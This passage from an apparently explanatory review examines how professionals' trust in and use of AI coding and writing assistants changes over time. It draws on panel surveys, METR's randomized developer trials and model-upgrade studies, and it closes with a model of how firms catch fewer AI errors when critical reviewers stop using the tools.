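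The engineers' experience of the work was less steady. Vella and Blincoe asked whether AI had improved or worsened the mental effort of the job, the ability to concentrate without interruption, and the speed and usefulness of feedback. The share who said it had worsened at least one of these rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. But the average ratings for effort and concentration fell only slightly, possibly by chance, and the rating for feedback improved. For concentration, 35% of the engineers gave a lower rating than six months earlier and 27% gave a higher one.

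This looks like a mild form of the third view, in which people keep using a tool while growing less happy with it. The questionnaires had no trust scale, though, so the nearest evidence is the engineers' comments and worries. One wrote that six months earlier they had been more cautious and checked far more facts, while another said checking now took more time. The share whose main worry was whether AI code would be easy to maintain rose from 3% to 19%. Code that is hard to maintain can take months to cause trouble, so it makes sense for this worry to grow with experience.

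Between the two questionnaires, 82% of the engineers also changed which assistants they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. An engineer who lost trust in ChatGPT and switched to the coding tool Cursor could still report daily use and higher productivity. The stable averages may therefore hide considerable disappointment with particular products.

### Developers' memories and logs

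*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 62 developers how their reliance on AI tools had changed since they first used them. It had increased for 38 of them (61.3%) and decreased for 9 (14.5%). The developers answered once, from memory, so the result depends on how well they recalled their earlier habits. More than a third had used AI for six months or less, and new users have more room to increase their reliance than to reduce it. The researchers had invited 1,231 people who had previously said they used AI, and only about 5% of them ended up in the results.

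At least two of the five developers interviewed had stopped using AI. One complained of wasting time looking for the right prompt. The other preferred to be responsible for their own code rather than have to understand someone else's solution and convince themselves it was correct. Researchers can evidently find people who have given up a tool, and those people will explain why if asked.

The second part of the study used two years of logs from 800 devices running JetBrains programming software. Sergeyuk and colleagues compared 400 devices on which someone had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 on which nobody had ever used it. A developer who tried the assistant in January and gave up in June would be in neither group, although logs could in principle show when each developer stopped using an assistant without relying on memory or questionnaire responses.

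In the logs, the number of characters persistent users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions grew by 102 a month, compared with about 8 for non-users. Persistent users may have been deleting more AI-written code, which would suggest they kept checking it. But the logs don't record who or what wrote the deleted code, and people who type more also have more of their own code to delete.

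### A dip in trust, then a recovery

People's opinions of a new tool may change partly because it stops being new. The novelty effect is the difference between people's first reactions to a technology and their reactions once they are used to it. *It Became My Buddy, But I’m Not Afraid to Disagree* (Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which children's interest in a dancing robot fell over three months and families' excitement about a robot vacuum cleaner fell over six.

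Kuang and colleagues looked for the effect among 12 people who evaluate how easy products are to use. Eight were professionals and four were graduate students who had done internships in the field. In five sessions over three weeks, the participants watched recordings of people trying out products and noted the problems those people ran into. In each session they analysed one recording alone and two with AI assistants, which suggested problems as the recording played. All 12 completed every session.

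The better of the two assistants found 76% of the problems that the researchers had identified themselves, and 93% of the problems it suggested were real. The weaker one found 54%, and 80% of its suggestions were real. Participants knew the assistants only as versions A and B. They rated the expertise of both about equally after the first session, but rated the weaker one lower from the second session on.

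After each recording, participants rated how much they agreed that they trusted the assistant. Trust was high in the first session, significantly lower in the second, and high again from the third session onward. One evaluator said she was very impressed at first, became more critical when she noticed mistakes, and knew what to expect after the third session. Others began sceptical and trusted the assistants more as they saw more correct suggestions, and one came to trust the better assistant more and the weaker one less.

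They ignored 8% of the suggestions in the first session and 16% in the second. In the third and fourth sessions, when trust had recovered, they still ignored 13% and 18%. They had apparently learned to reject more of the output without thinking worse of the assistant, as a person with well-calibrated trust in an imperfect tool might.

The dip may simply reflect which recordings people watched in each session. Kuang and colleagues report how closely the evaluators agreed on each recording, session by session, which suggests that everyone watched the same recordings in the same session. If the assistants happened to do worse in the second set, trust would have fallen and recovered without any novelty wearing off. Showing each person the recordings in a different order would have ruled this out. Three weeks and about six hours of use are also too little to show what happens over months.

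### Six surveys in ten months

A German research institute, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), has followed far more people for longer. Its project page, *HMC AI Trends*, describes a study of how trust in AI and willingness to hand tasks to it develop over six surveys. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports that 1,007 people in the United States answered the first survey in late 2024 and 434 answered the sixth in mid-2025. On average, about 15% dropped out between one survey and the next. Henestrosa's draft *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (2025) says the participants were mainly AI users, recruited through the research website Prolific. They were not chosen as professionals and don't represent the US population.

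In *Handing over the Pen?*, Luther and Kimmerle measured willingness to delegate by asking people how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional. In their first survey, people who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike were more willing to delegate writing to it.

Respondents' willingness to delegate personal writing to AI fell markedly over ten months, while their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable, according to WRKdefined's podcast summary *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*. They also became less willing to disclose information to AI. The summary doesn't name the study, but its design, six surveys of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months, matches IWM's. The summary gives no figures for the decline, so its size is unknown.

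WRKdefined interprets the pattern as calibration, which goes further than the evidence. Whether people's trust was calibrated depends on how good the AI's writing was, and nothing in the summary suggests anyone measured that. Willingness to delegate can also fall with no change in trust, because people may want to write a letter of condolence themselves however well an assistant could do it.

The stable result is more relevant for professionals, and it doesn't suggest that a typical user lost trust in AI at work during those months.

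Ehrhardt plans to analyse the trust data by comparing each person with their own average over the six surveys. People who find AI creepy probably trust it less than other people do, but that doesn't show that either opinion changes the other. If the lawyer usually rated her assistant's creepiness at 2 and one month gave it a 4, her score for that month would be +2, and Ehrhardt would check whether her trust was lower than usual two months later. Someone who always answered 4 would score 0 every time. Ehrhardt also plans to test whether a loss of usefulness lowers trust more than an equal gain raises it, which would extend the study of overcorrection beyond the laboratory.

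### Students whose paths split

An average can also stay level while individuals change in opposite directions. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Shah, Rexin and colleagues followed 71 programming students at the University of California, San Diego. The students completed surveys before and right after a lecture on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after using it for ten days to add a feature to a large existing program. About half had never used Copilot before.

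| Reported change in trust | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| No change | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" barely changed, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. But 28 students said their trust had risen during the project, and 26 said it had fallen. Of the 35 students whose trust rose after the lecture, 17 reported another rise after the project, and 14, a fifth of all the students in the study, reported a fall.

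All of the students worked on the same feature, but they gave different reasons for the change in their trust. Among those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Of the students whose trust fell, 54% also mentioned that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do parts of the work, but so did 29% of those whose trust rose. A student who had expected Copilot to finish the feature alone would be let down by this, while one who had expected it to be useless might be pleasantly surprised.

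### No typical path

The table compares the results. The measures differ so much that a fall in one study doesn't contradict a rise in another.

| Study | Period | Measure | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vella and Blincoe | 6 months | Frequency of use, perceived productivity | Stable |
| Sergeyuk and colleagues | Since first use | Reliance, from memory | Rise |
| Kuang and colleagues | 3 weeks | Trust | Dip, then recovery |
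| US panel (WRKdefined) | 10 months | Willingness to delegate personal writing | Decline |
| US panel (WRKdefined) | 10 months | Willingness to delegate professional writing | Fairly stable |
| Shah and colleagues | Lecture and 10-day project | Trust | Slight rise |

None of the studies of professionals found a steady decline in trust or use, though only Kuang and colleagues measured trust repeatedly. The only marked decline was in personal writing, among participants who were not selected by occupation. Studies that followed the same people therefore give little support to the idea that most professionals start out keen and gradually become disillusioned. Some individuals follow that path, as 14 of the students did, but about as many move in the opposite direction.

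The number of surveys limits which changes in trust a study can detect. With only two, an engineer whose trust collapsed in December and recovered by March would look as stable as one whose trust never changed. If Kuang and colleagues had asked about trust only in the first and last sessions, they would have missed the dip, and if they had stopped after the second, they would have reported a loss of trust. Detecting a dip takes at least three well-timed surveys, and researchers can't know in advance when it will come. Someone who uses an assistant all day may be disappointed within a week, while a lawyer who uses one for two contracts a month may not see a serious error until summer.

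A study can also miss early disillusionment if its participants have already been using AI for a while. Vella and Blincoe didn't record how long their engineers had been using AI before October 2024, and some may have had two years' experience. Shah and colleagues did record prior experience and found no significant difference between new and experienced users in how their trust changed, but each group had only about 35 students.

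### Why trust might recover

Trust can recover because the tool improves, because the person gets better at using it, or because she expects less of it. If the lawyer trusts her assistant again in September because an update fixed the missing liability caps, her doubts in June were justified, and so is her new confidence. If she has learned to give it one clause at a time, she gets better results from the same assistant. If she no longer expects complete summaries, she may be satisfied with output she would have rejected in March.

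Better tools can't explain the recovery in the study by Kuang and colleagues, because the researchers had prepared the assistants' suggestions in advance and did not change the assistants between sessions. The participants did become more skilled. Early on, many watched each recording twice, but by the fourth session nobody did. They also went from asking what the assistant could do to asking for help with wording and with ranking problems by importance. They found an average of 7.5 problems per recording in the fifth session, up from 6.3 in the third.

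The evaluator's remark that she knew what to expect suggests that expectations changed as well. This is a problem for every study that repeats a rating. Vella and Blincoe point out that an engineer who found AI frustrating six months ago may have changed what she counts as frustrating. The lawyer might rate her trust at 4 out of 5 in March, when she thinks 95% of summaries are usable, and again in September, when she thinks 70% are and considers that good for a machine. Her rating would show a full recovery even though her estimate had not recovered at all. Researchers could avoid this by also asking her how many of the next ten summaries she expects to be usable.

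In the later sessions, many of the evaluators worked faster by letting the recording run and accepting or editing suggestions without pausing, which doesn't necessarily mean they had become more skilled. One said she still double-checked the weaker assistant but no longer checked the better one. The better assistant was usually right, but it still missed about a quarter of the problems, so some of the recovered trust may have come from noticing fewer of its faults.

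For developers using ordinary commercial products, the causes are harder to separate. Between October 2024 and April 2025, the engineers changed tools and gained experience, while companies updated those tools. A study could separate these effects by keeping some people on an old version while others received the new one, or by comparing newcomers with experienced users on the same current model.

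The study also required the evaluators to keep working with the assistants after the disappointing second session, which gave their trust a chance to recover. Many professionals don't give themselves that chance, like the lawyer who stops using her assistant in June. Trust may often recover when people have to keep using an assistant but rarely when they are free to stop.

### When people who quit the tool also quit the study

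Following the same people removes the selection effect that affects yearly surveys. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, encountered that effect even in a six-month pilot study. It had 21 participants in its first round and 36 in its second, at least 15 of whom were new. Comparing only people who answered both times solves this, but it leaves out everyone who dropped out.

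Suppose a firm has 100 users of an assistant, and all of them rate their trust at 70 out of 100. Six months later, trust is still at 70 for 60 users but has fallen to 40 for the other 40, so the true average is 58. The disappointed users are less interested in a survey about AI, and only 40% of them answer the second one, compared with 80% of the others. The firm gets answers from 16 disappointed users and 48 contented ones, and the average across both groups is 62.5. Trust appears to have fallen by 7.5 points instead of 12, and 25% of users appear to have lost trust instead of 40%. Comparing each respondent's two answers gives the same 7.5-point drop, because everyone started at 70.

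Vella and Blincoe compared the engineers who stayed with those who left on six characteristics, including experience, role and country, and found no significant differences. More relevantly, their results show that in October the engineers who later stayed rated the effects of AI on effort, concentration and feedback almost exactly as the whole group did, with averages no more than 0.03 apart on a five-point scale. Those who left had therefore been no less happy at the start. But the disappointed users in the example also started out no less happy, so the October ratings don't show whether the leavers became disappointed later.

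The share of engineers who stopped using AI could also be anywhere from almost none to 40%. Vella and Blincoe sent the second questionnaire to everyone eligible from the first, including 15 engineers who had not been using AI in October. Four people replied that they did not use it. Even if all four were former users, only 4 of the 99 original users who replied had stopped. Another 59 original users did not complete the questionnaire, and the share would reach 40% if all of them had stopped too. Vella and Blincoe note that the 84% who reported higher productivity are 84% of continuing users, not of everyone who tried AI.

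The four non-users show another problem. Both questionnaires sent anyone who did not use AI straight to the end, so former users who replied could not say why they had stopped. The rule for choosing JetBrains devices could also exclude people who had given up the tool, even if they were willing to take part.

In the US panel, people may have been dropped for missing a single survey. The invitation in IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* says people are receiving it because they took part in the previous five. Many of the 573 people who had left by then may have done so for reasons unrelated to AI, such as being busy or bored. A $10 bonus for completing all six surveys also gave people who had lost interest in AI a reason to stay. If disillusioned users still left more often than others, willingness to delegate fell more steeply than reported. On the other hand, Henestrosa warns in the draft that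 participants may have been tired, especially in the longer first and sixth surveys, and tired people may answer less carefully.

The same people rated personal and professional writing in the same sitting, so neither dropout nor tiredness easily explains why the ratings diverged. This makes the difference between the ratings more reliable than either trend alone. It could still be misleading if people who stopped using AI at work were especially likely to leave the panel.

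Researchers can reduce the bias from dropouts by keeping former users in the study and giving them their own questions. They can also check the last answers people gave before leaving. If trust was already falling in that group, the remaining participants probably make the tool look better than it is. This check takes at least three surveys, and it misses anyone who lost trust after their last reply. Usage logs can fill part of that gap if researchers select people by when they started using the tool, rather than by whether they were still using it at the end.

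## Whether those who cut back judged the tools correctly

Surveying the same people for months can show that their opinion of a tool has changed, but not whether it is correct. To test whether it is, researchers have to measure both people's beliefs about the tool and its effect on the same work. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has done this in trials with software developers. Its results suggest that a developer who gave up on AI in early 2025 could have been right to do so then, but wrong to still avoid it a year later.

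### Slower but convinced they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial, which tested the AI tools of February to June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large programs whose code is public, and had spent an average of five years on them. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought that would be faster. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

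The developers finished 246 tasks of about two hours each. Tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a job that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it, but the developers would put it at 48. Outside experts in economics and machine learning, who stood to earn more for accurate forecasts, were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

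The developers had recorded these times themselves, so they had the evidence against their belief. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A developer who spent 71 minutes on a bug with AI could easily suppose it would have taken 90 without. Their forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at judging time.

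The developers were also critical of the assistant's work. They kept fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it. A person can evidently judge the quality of a tool's output realistically and still be wrong about whether using it saves time. Time savings are harder to judge because the time goes in small amounts to several activities. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible.

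Becker and colleagues found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and developers said the assistants did worse in large, complicated programs. The developers also had unwritten knowledge of their projects. One explained that a particular line had to stay so that older data would still work, but the model didn't have that information. Developers lost more time on tasks they knew well than on unfamiliar ones, as the break-even calculation would predict for someone already fast by hand. The researchers therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or to people working with unfamiliar code.

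After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Four or five stopped, depending on whether the percentage covers all 16 developers or only the 13 who received subscriptions from the researchers. They may have switched to a different assistant. If they went back to working without AI, the average result suggests they made the faster choice. But some developers in the trial seemed to work faster with AI, and some of those who stopped may have been among them.

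The majority who kept using the tools weren't necessarily mistaken either. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. But they also believed that AI made them faster, and on average it did not. The typical error in this group was to expect too much of AI, and a colleague who had stopped believing it saved time would have been closer to the truth than most of the experts.

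### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. The table compares the results reported in METR (2026) with those of the first trial. A minus sign means tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
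|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result proves that AI saved time. The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger. If the first trial and the returning developers are treated as separate samples, a shift this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. However, six of the original developers did not return, so the two groups are not fully comparable.

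METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for that reason. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest. If she used AI for all ten, she would finish in eight hours instead of ten, a saving of 20%. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

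Lower pay probably made the problem worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial but offered only $50 in the second, so developers had less reason to work without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the trial underestimated the average time without AI. Other developers used AI agents, which carry out longer pieces of work on their own, and did something else while the agents ran, so they found it hard to say how much time each task had taken.

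METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the one it measured. This inference assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. If they had no idea, holding back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for would not bias the result. They probably do have some idea. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's average effect, but they said it helped most with unfamiliar work, which is where they lost the least time.

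METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. But METR calls the trial very weak evidence for the size of any improvement, and it bases its belief that developers are now faster partly on conversations with them. The first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed. A developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't show that it saves her time either, because she would refuse just as firmly if she were wrong about the hours saved.

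Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Even the most favourable end of the returning developers' interval, a 38% cut in time, means working only 1.6 times as fast.

Part of the gap may come from people doing tasks they would not have bothered with before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. METR therefore also asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. On one such question, the median answer was 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times for March 2025. March 2025 was one of the months when the developers in the first trial were losing time. The two groups were different people, but the survey gives little reason to think that beliefs have become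 more accurate. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the first trial.

### When a correct judgement goes out of date

A developer who was typical of the first trial and stopped using AI in the spring of 2025 would have saved about 11 minutes on every job that takes an hour by hand. If she was also typical of the returning developers, by the time of the second trial each of those jobs would have taken her about 11 minutes longer without AI than with it. She had not misread her evidence, but it came from a product that people no longer used.

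Outdated judgement is thus a third possibility, beside calibration and overcorrection. Like overcorrection, it leaves a person with too low an opinion of the current tool, but for a different reason. Suppose the company lawyer believes that half of her assistant's summaries are usable, and has not tried it since she stopped using it.

| Usable when she stopped | Usable now | What is wrong with her belief |
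|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Nothing |
| 70% | 70% | 20 points of overcorrection |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points out of date |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points of overcorrection, 20 points out of date |

A researcher who tested only the current assistant would find the same 40-point error in the last two rows. To tell them apart, she would also need test results for the version the lawyer had used. Anyone who wants to change the lawyer's mind in the third row needs to show her what the assistant does now. Telling her that she overreacted would be false and would give her good reason to stop listening.

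An improvement also has to be large enough to change the decision. On contracts that take 40 minutes to check, the assistant saves the lawyer time only if more than 83% of its summaries are usable, so an improvement from 70% to 90% should persuade her to use it again. It should not persuade her to send out summaries unchecked if an error could ruin a client. METR (2026) points out that some tasks are worth giving to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious and hard to detect. Someone who refuses to use AI for such tasks can still be right after several generations of better models.

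A wrong judgement can also become correct over time. The developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but METR later estimated an 18% reduction for those who came back. Anyone who kept the earlier belief would have ended up about right without learning anything, while a colleague who had measured the tool carefully and dropped it would have ended up wrong. Being right about an assistant today is therefore weak evidence that a person judged it well in the past.

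Trying a tool again every few months can keep a professional's judgement of its output up to date, since a lawyer can read ten summaries in an afternoon. But a short trial gives little evidence about time saved. METR needed 246 tasks to get an interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown in its first trial. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a developer who repeated the experiment on ten tasks could expect an interval from roughly half to two and a half times as long as the work takes without the tool. In practice she will have to go by how the work feels, which misled the developers in METR's first trial.

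### How fast the tools improved in 2026

A judgement goes out of date sooner if the tools improve faster. METR tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures from January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. By early 2026, METR's set had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were becoming harder to measure.

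Progress may be speeding up. Between August and October 2026, METR examined development at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

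None of this measures what a professional gains by returning to AI tools. A model with twice the time horizon does not do twice as much of a person's work. METR expects that a stronger model that needs help half as often will also fail in more complicated ways, so helping it will take longer each time.

The most direct evidence of how much a newer model helps is METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months later, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares only the two models. If the difference holds for other work, an opinion of AI formed on Opus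 4.6 in February was badly out of date by June.

A natural experiment with Fable 5 gave a very different result. On June 12, 2026, days after the model's release, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into a project) within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Developers who switched to a newer model at one of five other upgrades in 2026 also showed no clear gain.

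Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised this measure by only about seven percentage points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer had merged their own request in 95% of cases. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied with the work, and developers with a weaker model could reach that point by doing more of it themselves. In METR's experiment, by contrast, participants could always make the program faster, so a better model's benefit was more likely to show up in the results.

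Hua also checked whether developers did more work after the upgrades. Those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A new model is therefore unlikely to have nearly doubled their output within a week, although they may have used the time it saved for something else.

The developers' own choices are consistent with this modest benefit. They used Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests when it was first available, but in only 27% after access returned. Some decline was likely, because Hua had selected people who tried the model in its first three days. By Hua's measure, the developers lost little or nothing by using it less, though a manager looking at the logs might have concluded that two thirds of its users had wrongly lost faith in a better model.

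Someone who stopped using AI because it could not do her job unaided may still be right. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But a model that falls short of that standard can still save an employee time, so the result doesn't justify giving up assistants altogether.

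### Where too much reliance is likelier, and where too little

People who still use an AI tool seem more likely to overrate it, while those who have stopped seem more likely to underrate it. The first trial suggests that even careful experts can overrate the time a tool saves them, especially on work they already do quickly. People who have stopped don't see what the current version could do. If tools keep improving, more of these people will rely on AI too little each year, even if each of them was right to stop at the time.

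In the laboratory forecasting experiments, people relied on the model too little from the start, but they had to accept all of its forecasts or none. The developers could take what they liked from the assistant and discard the rest, which makes it easier to keep using the assistant without noticing that working with it is slow overall.

The answer also depends on whose time is counted. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work, from code changes to calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, because reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. A programmer at one of these firms could be right that AI makes her faster while the colleague who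 reviews her code is right that it slows him down. If he argues for using it less, he may be judging its effect on the firm better than she is, because he sees the extra review work and she does not.

In medicine, the studies of AI scribes don't settle which error is more common, because the clinicians who complained of slow editing were not the ones whose editing was timed. METR's trials also give only indirect evidence about the judgement of people who cut back, because participants didn't need to have given up AI. A better test would recruit developers who have stopped using AI, ask them how much time they think the current tools would save, and time them on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They would have to use AI on the tasks assigned to it, whereas METR only allows them to, because those with the lowest opinion of the tools might otherwise leave them switched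 off. They would also need enough time to get used to tools that may have changed a great deal since they stopped.

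## What happens to oversight when critical users leave

When the company lawyer stopped giving contracts to her AI assistant in June, her firm lost someone who had caught the assistant's mistakes. The loss is the same whether she judged the assistant correctly or overreacted to two bad summaries. Vendors test their products, but usually only the user sees what an assistant wrote about a particular contract, so users do much of the checking. If the most careful users leave first, those who remain will miss more faults and report fewer, so the assistant will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

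This reasoning is old and fairly sound, but the evidence that it describes AI assistants is much weaker.

### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the general case in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers who notice that a product has got worse can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain to the people responsible, which he called voice. Managers can see from falling sales that something is wrong, and they can also learn from complaints what it is. Customers who care most about quality would make the most useful complaints, but they are also likely to leave first if they can find a good alternative. Managers then hear little from the customers who remain, even as the product gets worse.

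The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman developed the idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. Businesses with cargo to ship, potentially the railways' most vocal customers, quickly switched to trucks. Because the government owned and subsidized the railways, their managers did not much mind the lost revenue. Competition had removed the complaints without putting any pressure on the managers. Hirschman thought public schools could suffer similarly if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private ones.

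An AI assistant that an employer pays for partly resembles those railways. When a lawyer stops using Copilot, Microsoft immediately stops getting her complaints, but her firm keeps paying unless it later gives up her seat.

Loyalty, the third part of the model, makes dissatisfied customers wait before leaving and gives them a reason to complain. But Hirschman thought a company needs some alert customers to leave, so that it notices the problem, and some inert ones to stay, so that it has money coming in while it fixes the problem.

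His model suggests that people complain less when they can easily leave. Beard, Macher and Mayo tested this conjecture in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, using data on complaints about local telephone service. In their theory, industry structure could either increase or reduce complaints, but the data gave the conjecture considerable support.

AI users can easily leave a tool. Recon Analytics found that 62% had tried at least two tools and 52% regularly used a second one. A dissatisfied user can ask a rival tool the same question faster than they can write a complaint. But most people who switch keep their old tool, so they can still report its faults, though they will see fewer of them.

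### When doubters leave a group

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) suggests that a cult can become more fanatical after a failed prophecy because its most sceptical members leave. This raises the average strength of belief even if nobody who stays has changed their mind. Yudkowsky compares the process to the way physicists cool a gas by trapping its atoms behind an energy barrier slightly higher than their average energy. Only unusually fast atoms escape, and they take more than the average energy with them, so the average energy of the rest falls.

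Yudkowsky describes a second step after this selection effect. Once the moderates have gone, undecided members hear arguments from only one side and become more extreme themselves. Something similar could happen at work. A lawyer who finds that a summary omits a liability cap will probably tell her colleagues, who may then check their own summaries for the same mistake. After she stops using the assistant, they no longer get such warnings.

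The essay's evidence is anecdotal. It includes a split among the novelist Ayn Rand's followers, a mailing list that moved to the political left after insults from other members drove out most of its libertarians, and a flying-saucer cult described in *When Prophecy Fails*, a study that critics have since disputed. None of these cases includes a count of who believed what before and after.

A group can also become more extreme without losing anyone. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who discuss a question together often end up with stronger versions of the views they already held. A team of AI enthusiasts could therefore grow more enthusiastic just by talking to each other.

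### A hundred faults and a hundred reviewers

Suppose a firm's assistant produces 1,000 documents a month, 100 of them faulty, and 100 reviewers check ten documents each. Forty reviewers are critical users who catch 70% of the faulty documents they check, and sixty are uncritical users who catch 20%. On average, the critical users get 40 of the faulty documents and catch 28, while the uncritical users get 60 and catch 12. Together they catch 40 of the 100 faulty documents.

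Half the critical reviewers then leave, and everyone else shares their work. The remaining twenty get 25 faulty documents and catch 17.5, while the uncritical reviewers get 75 and catch 15. The firm now catches 32.5 faults a month. If the other twenty also leave, it catches 20. In general, when the critical share of the reviewers is c, the number caught is

20 + 50c.

| Reviewers | Critical share | Faults caught | Faults missed |
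|---|---|---|---|
| 40 critical, 60 uncritical | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 20 critical, 60 uncritical | 25% | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| No critical, 60 uncritical | 0% | 20 | 80 |
| 40 critical, 30 uncritical | 57% | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| 40 critical, 160 uncritical | 20% | 30 | 70 |

Whether departures weaken checking depends on who leaves. In the fourth row, half the uncritical reviewers have left and checking has improved. In the last row, nobody has left, but the firm has added 100 uncritical reviewers and catches fewer faults than if it had lost half its critical ones. A firm that gives everyone an assistant at once could weaken its checking this way even if no critical users give up on it.

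After all the critical reviewers have left, reported faults fall from 40 to 20, although the assistant still gets 100 documents wrong. The manager would see the same fall if everyone had stayed and an update had cut the number of faulty documents from 100 to 50. She can't tell from the reports alone which has happened, and an improved assistant would be better news to give her boss.

The true loss could be larger or smaller than the table shows. The sixty who remain must each check nearly 17 documents instead of ten. If they spend no more time in total and their catch rate falls in proportion, they will catch 12 faults instead of 20. But some of them may have been careless because they relied on careful colleagues, a form of what Baltes and colleagues call trust laundering. If they start checking properly and their catch rate rises to 40%, the firm will catch as many faults as before.

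The effect also depends on who takes over the work. The company lawyer went back to reading the contracts herself rather than passing her summaries to a less careful colleague. If all forty critical reviewers did the same, the assistant would produce 600 documents, 60 of them faulty, and the remaining reviewers would catch 12 faults and miss 48. Leaving aside mistakes in the work done by hand, the firm would be a little safer than at the start, when it missed 60. But it would report only 12 faults instead of 40, so the vendor would learn much less about what was wrong with its product.

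### Whether critical users leave first

To test this premise directly, researchers would have to measure how well users catch faults and then track who leaves. No study described so far has done this, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

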